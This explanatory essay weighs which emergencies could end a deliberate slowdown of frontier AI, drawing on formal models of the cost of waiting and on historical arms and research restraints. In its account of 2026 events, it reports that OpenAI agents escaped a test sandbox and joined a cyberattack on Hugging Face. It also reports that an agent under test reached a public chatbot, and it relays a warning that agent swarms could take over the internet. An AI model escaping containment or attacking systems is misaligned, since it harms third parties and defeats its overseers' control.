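# Future needs that could end a deliberate slowdown of frontier AI

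## What a slowdown of frontier AI restrains, and how a need could end it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training runs meant to surpass them. In late 2026, the companies developing it include Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in how fast these models become more capable. The strictest kind is a pause, in which frontier training stops for a time. During 2026, many people inside the companies came to favor a milder kind they call pacing, in which training continues but capabilities grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

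A slowdown of frontier AI is easiest to maintain when nobody badly wants what it withholds. A pandemic, a war, an energy or climate emergency, years of weak productivity or the public cost of an aging population could each create that demand, if people came to believe that a more capable model would help. Here, a "need" means a problem serious enough that people demand a technology they had agreed to hold back. How strong the demand can become depends on what a slowdown withholds, which is less than the phrase "slowdown of frontier AI" suggests.

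### What stops and what carries on

Companies build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model first learns general patterns from an enormous amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Staff then test the model, use it inside the company (often for research toward its successor) and may release it to customers. A slowdown always applies to the next model and can apply at any of these stages.

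Models already in use remain available during a slowdown of frontier AI. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, for instance, leaves its current lineup available, as Rojas noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). A slowdown also need not restrict specialized AI, because a system built for one task, such as predicting the shape a protein folds into, does not need a frontier training run. A vaccine laboratory or a grid operator therefore keeps every tool it had when the slowdown began and can go on acquiring new specialized ones. It goes without the better general models it would otherwise have had by now.

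That difference starts at zero and widens with time, and at the recent pace of progress it would widen fast. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimated in the fall of 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By that estimate, Anthropic could halve its pace and still improve its models about as fast as it did in late 2025.

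### The measures of 2026

A security failure led to the year's restraint. In July, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing unreleased models. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026).

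More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Experts told Nolan that the companies want a neutral party that can verify that all of them are slowing at once, because a company that slows down alone falls behind less cautious rivals.

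OpenAI twice halted training on its own. It stopped some training for two weeks from late July and disclosed this on August 18, when ABC News covered it in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The second halt followed an incident, which Kahn dates to September 20, in which an agent under test found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, then resumed on October 1 after tightening security, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI tied the length of both halts to fixing particular faults and had no plan to hold back the field.

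In September, Pachocki called for an industry-wide slowdown, as Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked with staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. But Siddiqui (2026) thought agreement might be hard to reach, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

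Amodei (2026) made the argument at greatest length, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave two reasons. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which he thought had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He argued that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents, just as ready to defy its developers' intentions, might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step, but the other two require partners.

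On November 30 Anthropic went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlined a federal law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He also announced steps that Anthropic was taking on its own, which Constantin set out in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026):

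- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend it if safety progress disappoints.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones. Amodei calls this an experiment that may grow longer.
- General releases of new frontier models wait until Anthropic has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse.

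Amodei considers six weeks a substantial concession because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours. They hold that it is imperative to continue building smarter AI, but they want limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a company would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and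 Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), read the proposal as a fancy way of setting no limits at all. That is accurate for December 2026, since the proposal binds nobody, but it would not be accurate for thresholds that companies had agreed on and someone checked.

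All of these measures are voluntary. Anthropic did suspend two models for several weeks in the summer to comply with US export controls, but those controls restricted access to finished models, not training. Each company decides how long to hold back its training. Anthropic's pretraining delay runs until January at the earliest, and the company has set no end date for its 14-day wait or its halt on releases. The staff statement and OpenAI's proposal have no duration because neither restrains anything yet.

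### Weeks or years

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has estimated how much time Anthropic's steps would gain. The figures below are medians from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026).

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Anthropic, voluntary | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
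| 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | Anthropic, voluntary experiment | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| The same wait, set at 60–90 days | Amodei's proposal for a federal law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

The first figure is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the company can presumably start in January with better methods than it had in November. Lifland thinks the model understates this delay a little. The estimates for the waiting periods are generous in assuming that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, and in the 60–90-day case to every incremental improvement from January 2027. All of these estimates come from people who want stronger measures. They also rest on guesses about how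 much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody has a long record of forecasting, so the ranking of the measures is easier to believe than the exact numbers.

The group wants a slowdown of many years. Lifland does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI do what its developers intend. The American lead over China is far shorter than the time required, so the slowdown would need an international agreement. The group would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate, and resume as slowly as it safely could if China proved determined to race. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. He and the group disagree mainly about how quickly safety researchers can become confident that AI is safe.

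The longer a slowdown lasts, the more emergencies it is likely to face. If one kind of emergency has a chance *h* of happening in any given year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one during a slowdown of *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. With an illustrative *h* of 5 percent, that chance is about 0.6 percent over six weeks, 10 percent over two years and 40 percent over ten years. With five independent kinds of emergency, each at 5 percent, the chance of at least one rises to about 3 percent, 40 percent and 92 percent over the same periods.

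Emergencies are not independent, since one can cause another, as when a war leads to an energy shortage. This clustering makes periods without an emergency somewhat more likely than the formula implies. Even so, a delay that ends in January will probably be over before a new emergency occurs, while a ten-year slowdown would probably face at least one. The same epidemic would also be a stronger argument for resuming in year eight than in year one, because the gap between the models people have and the models they might have had keeps growing.

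### Ways out

The form of a restraint determines how people can end it. The plainest way is repeal by the legislature or group of governments that imposed it. Repeal happens in public and takes a majority, so people who want to resume development have to persuade many others that the need is real.

If a limit has an end date, letting it expire takes less effort than repealing it, because opponents only have to prevent an extension. Anthropic's delay works this way, since pretraining begins in January unless the company decides otherwise. If an emergency came in the last weeks before the end date, the limit could lapse without anyone having to argue that it was a mistake.

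An exemption lets one project or purpose go ahead while the general restraint stays in force. Exemptions are harder to keep narrow for frontier AI than for many other technologies because frontier models are general-purpose. A model that is the best at designing antiviral drugs because it reasons better in general will probably also be better at finding security flaws and at helping to build its own successor. Regulators could restrict who uses it and for what, but the capability the slowdown was meant to delay would already exist.

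Withdrawal means that a participant leaves the slowdown. International agreements often set terms for leaving, such as notice periods or emergency clauses, but a company can drop a voluntary commitment without notice. Its rivals would then find it hard to keep their own commitments. Lotz noted in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, and a lead of a few months does not last long once a competitor speeds up again. Governments also face pressure to withdraw. Amodei's first stated reason for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and an official who came to fear that outcome could use the same reason to abandon a milder restraint.

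The last way out is quiet non-compliance, in which a participant pretends to hold back but trains anyway, or stretches the definitions. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic itself judges which ones do. The outside evaluators who have begun work there should make stretching the definitions harder, but the signatories of the July statement wrote that the world still lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier deliberately. A grave need would make non-compliance more attractive, because people who would normally report a breach might sympathize with it.

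As of December 2026, no law sets the pace of frontier training, so there is not yet one to repeal or seek an exemption from. The existing measures can lapse, or a company can drop or evade them. A statute of the kind Amodei proposes would make it harder to leave the slowdown, and would also give those who argue for an urgent need somewhere to apply for relief.

### Four tests for a need

Some emergencies strengthen restraint. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to stop training, and a worse incident of that kind would probably halt more training. Four tests help to judge which of the needs that weaken restraint could end a slowdown.

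A need is *credible* if it is likely to arise during the slowdown. Its likelihood depends as much on the length of the slowdown as on the hazard, so the same need can be very unlikely to arise during a six-week delay but close to certain during a twenty-year treaty.

A need is *shared* if the people whose consent sustains the slowdown feel it. At present, those people are the executives, directors and investors of a few companies. Under a federal law, they would be members of Congress and the voters who elect them, and under a treaty they would include the government of China. A debt crisis in one country might end that country's law without persuading its treaty partners to abandon the slowdown.

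A need is *lasting* if it continues for longer than it takes to build a new model and put it to use. A company that restarts training during an emergency gets no benefit until it has finished pretraining, reinforcement learning and testing, and somebody has put the model to work. A shortage that ends within three months therefore gives little reason to restart training.

*Frontier dependence* is the degree to which meeting the need requires models more capable than those already available. If vaccine factories, electrical transformers or nurses are in short supply, a better model helps only to the extent that it can increase that supply.

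A new strain of influenza could circulate worldwide for three years during a ten-year slowdown. Such an outbreak is a credible risk over a decade, every government would feel it, and it would last long enough for a company to train a new model and use it. But if specialized AI and the general models already in use can design a good vaccine within days, and the remaining delay is in clinical trials and manufacturing, the need passes three tests and fails the fourth, because restarting frontier training would hardly make the vaccine available sooner.

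Even when a need doesn't depend on new frontier models, a frightened public might demand a restart because it is mistaken about what would help. But defenders of the slowdown can offer wider use of existing models as a less drastic remedy.

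## Formal models of what waiting costs

Even in a year without an emergency, a slowdown of frontier AI could mean that some people die whom better AI would have saved. Philosophers and economists have built models that weigh this loss against the risk of building dangerous AI too soon. These models make it possible to calculate how bad an emergency would have to be before restarting became the better choice.

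### Bostrom's model of life expectancy

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks which launch date would give people now alive the longest expected lives. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which he represents as a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year. In his model, medicine after a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400 a year, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone at once.

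If the only options are to launch now or never, launching gives the longer expected life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years is more than 40 years, where *x* is the chance of failure, which is true for any *x* below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

These cutoffs have little bearing on a slowdown, which delays AI without giving it up. Bostrom therefore lets the risk of failure shrink by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying at the usual rate. The best delay then depends on how high the risk is at the start and how fast it shrinks:

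| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because the research is soon finished, and usually also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Discounting future years of life by 3 percent a year makes people less eager to gamble for a very long life. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, this discounting raises the best delay from zero to 29 years.

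In a more elaborate version of the model, safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months, or a few years, before wide use. Anthropic's halt on general releases fits that plan better than its delay of pretraining does.

Bostrom also modeled a world that becomes more dangerous, with the annual death rate doubling to 5 percent once the system exists. In one scenario, the best pause for an initial risk of 20 percent fell from 1.3 years to 6.6 months, but for a risk of 50 percent it stayed at 1.3 years. With today's population, that doubling would mean about 200 million extra deaths a year.

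Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, whose existence also depends on avoiding extinction, and counting them would favor longer delays. Bostrom stresses that nobody controls the launch date and that a real pause could go wrong, for example if a national security exemption pushed the work into the military or a temporary halt became permanent. He does not endorse any particular policy, but the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

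The constant death rate affects the results more than any of these limits. According to Our World in Data's *Births and deaths*, 63 million people died in 2025, about 0.77 percent of the world's population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so a constant rate of 2.5 percent puts far too many deaths in the first few years, when a slowdown would happen. If Bostrom's formula uses 0.75 percent instead, the best delay for an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year grows from 8 months to about 11 years. The true answer lies between the two, because people now alive would grow older during the wait and die at a rising rate.

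### Jones's model of growth and risk

Many of the needs that could end a slowdown concern income more than survival. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume.

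In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. A year of life in the United States is now worth about six times a year's consumption, and that multiple rises as people get richer. Society should keep using the AI until the multiple reaches the ratio of growth to risk, which here is 10. With γ at 1, that takes 40 years, in which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three. With γ at 2, it takes four and a half years, in which consumption grows 57 percent and the total risk reaches 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the ratio is 5, which is below today's multiple, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up the two risk figures to illustrate the mechanism.

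His second model has a single risk at the moment of adoption, and AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. The highest acceptable risk changes a great deal if AI also halves mortality, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent:

| Curvature (γ) | Acceptable risk, mortality unchanged | Acceptable risk, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life, so fewer ordinary deaths directly offset a higher risk of extinction. Extra consumption cannot offset that risk once people are close to the ceiling on utility. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity to the curvature of utility. When curvature is above 1, very little extinction risk is tolerable, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

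If γ is 2 or more, a need to save lives is therefore a much better reason to take risks with AI than a need to protect income. The exception is a loss of income that leaves people much poorer, because each dollar then matters more to them. In the first model, with a 2 percent yearly risk and γ at 2, a lasting fall in consumption of more than about 14 percent would make using the AI worthwhile. In an ordinary recession, consumption falls much less than that and later recovers.

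Jones's model leaves out spending on safety and the option of delaying until the risk has fallen. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, added pauses to the model, then found a coding error in August 2025. In the corrected version, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

A simple rule captures the choice between launching now and waiting a little longer. Let *m* be the yearly death rate and *r* the risk of disaster if AI is launched at time *t*. Suppose that successful AI would end most mortality. What matters most to people alive today is then the chance of living until the launch and also surviving it, which is

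*e*^(−*mt*) × (1 − *r*).

Waiting pays as long as this chance is growing. Its growth rate is −*r*′/(1 − *r*) − *m*, where *r*′ is the yearly change in *r*, a negative number if waiting makes AI safer. So people should wait while

−*r*′/(1 − *r*) > *m*.

The left side is the yearly gain in the chance of surviving the launch, and the right side is the share of people who die in a year of waiting. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs safety progress against background risk in much the same way. Binder was surprised that a risk of a few percent could so easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

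If the risk starts at 10 percent and falls by 2 points a year, the left side is 0.02/0.90, or 2.2 percent. That is roughly three times the death rate of about 0.75 percent, so waiting is better. With Bostrom's 2.5 percent in place of that death rate, launching at once would be slightly better.

A pandemic raises *m*. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) that 13.3 to 16.6 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than past trends would predict. The central estimate of 14.9 million adds about 0.1 percentage point to each year's death rate. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) puts excess deaths in 2021, the worst year, at 10.4 million, which adds about 0.13 percentage point.

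During another pandemic the size of COVID-19, the comparison would be 2.2 percent against 0.85 percent, and people should still wait. A pandemic would reverse that answer only if it killed about 120 million extra people a year, roughly 15 times COVID-19's average annual toll in its first two years.

The result holds for a wide range of assumptions about safety research, but not all. At an initial risk of 10 percent, the break-even rate of safety progress is about 0.68 points a year in normal times and 0.77 points during such a pandemic. The pandemic would change the decision only if progress fell between those two figures. If the risk instead shrinks by 20 percent a year, rather than by a fixed number of points, waiting is worthwhile for about five years, and a pandemic in the final months of that wait could bring the best launch date forward by up to seven months.

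All of this assumes that AI would end most mortality immediately. If AI only halved the death rate, the threshold in the example would drop from 0.75 percent to about 0.33 percent, and the case for waiting would be stronger. It would also be stronger if the new model took two years to train and put to use, because a pandemic like COVID-19 may be over by then. The rule also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equal to a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies. Jones makes the same assumption and notes that many people would consider the risk of everybody dying much worse.

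### Whether waiting makes AI safer

The other main assumption is that *r* falls during the wait. If safety research makes no progress, *r*′ is zero and there is no reason to wait. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates the danger of using AI models from the danger of developing stronger ones. The first grows with every month that a model of a given capability is in use, while the second depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Slowing down prolongs the first danger and does not by itself change the second. A month of delay reduces total risk only if the safety knowledge gained in that month removes more future danger than the existing models add.

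His numerical scenario covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that full-speed development would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. On those figures, a one-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points, while about 0.06 percent of people die in an ordinary month. A pandemic like COVID-19 would barely change that comparison. But a pause stops being worthwhile around month 16, when the models in use are already dangerous and little development remains. The risk figures come from people who favor a strong slowdown, so how the benefit of pausing changes over time is more informative than its size.

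Developers can also improve safety without waiting, by giving safety research some of the computing power that now serves customers. Gan estimates that this could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any advance in capability (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). It would leave less computing power for people who use AI today, and in an emergency they might be the first to object.

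### A short need with a permanent effect

Suppose a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2.5 percent chance of starting in any year. The earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, gives about a 0.3 percent chance that at least one starts during a six-week delay and about a 22 percent chance during a ten-year slowdown.

These pandemics add little to the expected harm of a slowdown. If a pandemic that kills 14.9 million people has a 2.5 percent chance of occurring each year, that is about 370,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 63 million deaths from all causes. That risk would not be a reason to shorten a planned ten-year slowdown. The greater danger to the plan is that a pandemic leads people to abandon the slowdown permanently.

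A temporary need can have a lasting effect on AI development. Suppose a pandemic in the third year of a ten-year slowdown leads a government to permit one large training run. The pandemic ends 18 months later, but the model still exists as a file that anyone with access can copy. The government could order the company to stop running it, much as export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026. It could also order every copy deleted, but inspectors would struggle to confirm that none survived. The staff would still know which methods worked, and rivals would know that such a model was possible. If other companies then refused to continue the slowdown, an 18-month emergency would have ended it seven years early.

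People who keep waiting can still restart next month, but they cannot return to a world without a model once they have trained it. As long as the course of an emergency is uncertain, this asymmetry is a reason to wait somewhat longer than the simple rule implies, because the rule ignores the value of keeping the option open.

Restarting also gets easier as time passes. In Gan's scenario, a leading developer's computing power quadruples in a year. A company that starts a year late can follow the same development path with an eighth of its computing power, instead of the half it would have needed before. Bostrom similarly warns that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, capabilities could leap ahead when it ends. If an emergency ends a long slowdown at a late stage, the jump in capabilities could therefore be bigger and riskier than if the emergency had come near the start.

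Bostrom's case for pausing late suggests that an emergency training run could help safety researchers by giving them the real system to study. But they would have to study it before anyone used it widely, and a government that had allowed the training because of an emergency would want to use the model immediately.

### What governments respond to

These models describe what a planner who counted every life equally would do, but governments do not count lives that way. They do not suspend normal rules over the roughly 63 million deaths a year from familiar causes, yet they closed schools and borders over COVID-19, which at first added about 7 million a year. If officials gave each pandemic death about 15 times the weight of an ordinary one, the example above would favor launching. Most officials also care mainly about deaths in their own country, where the death rate can rise far above the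 world average.

Rivals can have an even stronger effect, through *r* in the waiting rule. If a less careful competitor will launch next year anyway, another year of waiting may not reduce the risk at all. A developer's private incentives also differ from the public interest. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces the incentive to race to three sources: impatience, competition with rivals, and the fact that everyone shares the danger one developer creates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

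Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants could choose a safe or an unsafe way to develop a technology. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe one, and participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. The experiment is better evidence about the effect of falling behind than a model that assumes a single planner, though a laboratory game cannot establish how a president or a chief executive would act.

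In some formal models, competitors can have reason to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading country and a lagging one, and concludes that self-interest could lead both to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race or pace themselves. If the hazard is low, there is no stable outcome in which two tied firms both pace themselves permanently. If it is high, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not. In between, either can persist, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. An emergency could then destabilize a slowdown just by making each firm suspect that the other is about to restart. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms care less about the future, as they might during a war or financial crisis unrelated to AI.

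## Past restraints that met an urgent need: which gave way and which held

Governments have several times held back a dangerous weapon or line of research and then faced an urgent reason to go ahead. In the five cases below, officials loosened one restraint project by project and abandoned two with almost no warning. Five countries lawfully withdrew from a fourth. The fifth, a ban on poison gas, held on Europe's battlefields through nearly six years of war.

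### A research pause with an exemption clause

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or deadly. Accidents at federal laboratories had alarmed officials, who wanted time to weigh the risks. The U.S. Government (2014) published its plan on October 17 and allowed less than a year for writing a new policy. A footnote in the plan let the head of a funding agency exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The agency head had to make that finding in writing, as the U.S. Government (2014) explained to researchers in November.

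When the pause was announced, there was already an urgent need for research on MERS, a respiratory disease first identified in 2012 that had sickened hundreds of people in the Middle East and killed many of them. Within a week, a biologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) pointed out that the pause had affected work on MERS, KCUR (2014) reported. In December the NIH granted waivers for experiments meant to help test vaccines and drugs against the disease, according to KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of earlier influenza experiments, supported letting coronavirus research resume because nobody doing it was trying to make the viruses more contagious in people. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, whose influenza experiments had started the controversy, did not apply for a waiver, and that work stayed on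 hold.

The NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. Its director, Francis Collins, later put the number at 21 and said that 10 of them received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The exemptions may have helped the pause last 38 months, more than three times as long as planned, because the researchers with the most urgent projects had less reason to fight it.

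The pause ended without an emergency, after the government finished its review. On December 19, 2017, the NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* replaced it with a department-level review of each risky proposal. Collins did not consider this a significant change, since officials had been assessing projects one by one all along. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that Inglesby would have liked to see the new review working before the pause ended.

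The 2014 exemption existed for emergencies like COVID-19, yet the rules that followed the pandemic were stricter. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for the most dangerous of this research and requires an independent review of borderline projects. In a declared health emergency, or if national security is at stake, an agency head can ask for a faster review but cannot waive the requirement. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would impede responses to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Many supporters of a ban suspect that COVID-19 itself began with a laboratory accident, so they saw it as a reason for more restraint, just as OpenAI saw the Hugging Face attack.

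### A test moratorium without a treaty

From late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The moratorium was based on parallel declarations. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, and in August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the others did too. All three countries hurried through more tests before the talks opened on October 31 (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

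The talks stalled over inspections. American negotiators wanted inspectors on Soviet territory to tell small underground tests from earthquakes, and the Soviet side wanted what amounted to a veto over their visits. The Pentagon pressed for new tests throughout the talks, and Soviet commanders pressed their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for the same.

In June 1961 Khrushchev renewed an ultimatum over West Berlin, which American, British and French troops protected. On August 30 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and the first explosion came 49 hours later, according to Time's *A Bang in Asia*. The moratorium had lasted about 34 months and ended less than three months after the ultimatum.

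Moscow said the danger of war over Berlin justified the tests. The White House (1961) called this a pretext, since the Soviet government had created the crisis itself. A week later, US intelligence agencies gave a fuller explanation in a secret estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). They thought Soviet generals had growing technical reasons to test, most urgently for missile defense, and that Western firmness over Berlin then added a political reason. The leadership probably decided in late July, when workers had already been preparing the test site for many months.

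The same analysts thought it very unlikely that testing new designs could improve Soviet forces within the next few months. In the Berlin crisis, then, the tests were a way to frighten people, though they served a military purpose over the longer term.

President Kennedy resumed underground tests in mid-September and atmospheric tests the following spring. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, while Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests by all three countries in the six years from 1953 to 1958. Weapons designers could work on new ideas during the moratorium but not test them, so one would expect a burst of tests when it ended. This burst resembles the jump in capabilities that Bostrom fears at the end of an AI pause.

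In August 1963 the three governments returned to a narrower form of restraint, banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests because they still could not agree on inspections. The treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, a real gain for public health, but it also made underground testing routine, and the development of new weapons continued.

### Submarine rules and a decision made in advance

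The London Naval Treaty of 1930 required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until the crew and passengers were safe, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. These rules had no end date and still bound the United States in December 1941.

The rules were also hard to follow. A submarine on the surface is easy to damage, and the treaty protected armed merchant ships as fully as unarmed ones. In 1935 Hyman Rickover, a lieutenant commander in the US Navy, predicted that navies would ignore the rules for this reason, according to HistoryNet's review of *Execute Against Japan*, a 2009 history by the naval officer Joel Ira Holwitt.

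About four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Navy's chief of operations ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan, which allowed submarines to sink merchant ships without warning. On its face, this is the clearest example of an emergency overriding a restraint.

According to Holwitt, however, the chief of operations, Admiral Harold Stark, and his head of war planning had been steering the Navy toward unrestricted warfare since December 1940. According to StrategyPage's *Execute against Japan*, Holwitt has demolished the common view that the decision resulted from Pearl Harbor alone. The attack fixed the date of a change that senior officers had spent a year preparing. The submarine commanders who had to carry it out were less prepared. Wisecup (2010) notes in *Execute Against Japan* that many had believed they would be personally liable if they torpedoed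 a merchant ship without warning.

The United States ordered its navy to disregard the rules, as Germany had already done in the Atlantic, but did not repeal them or withdraw from them. American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant shipping Japan lost in the war.

After the war, the Allies tried the German admiral Karl Dönitz, in part for unrestricted submarine warfare. Starrett's *Whatever Sinks Your Boat* recounts that the American admiral Chester Nimitz told the tribunal the United States had waged the same kind of warfare from its first day in the war. The judges found that Dönitz had broken the submarine rules but did not base his sentence on those breaches. The rules remained law, but the court had declined to punish a breach that both sides had committed.

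### Landmines and a lawful exit

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel landmines. The three Baltic states joined between 2003 and 2005, and Poland in 2012, according to the Free Press Journal's *Lithuania, Latvia & Estonia Officially Submit Withdrawal Notices From Ottawa Convention*. Finland also joined in 2012, but Russia never joined.

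In 2025 all five countries decided to leave the landmine ban treaty, citing the growing military danger from Russia, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). The Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* attributes Finland's withdrawal to its defense needs in a worse security environment.

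Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reported that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on June 27, 2025, that they would leave the treaty. That was 40 months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The treaty requires six months' notice, so their withdrawals took effect on December 27. Finland gave notice on July 10, and its withdrawal took effect on January 10, 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted*. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, expected Poland's to take effect on February 20.

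If a country is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over, as the United Nations (2025) noted when announcing Estonia's departure. This condition keeps a country bound by the ban when it is most tempted to break it, but it also gives a worried government a reason to leave early, because it cannot lawfully leave once an invasion has begun. All five countries left in peacetime.

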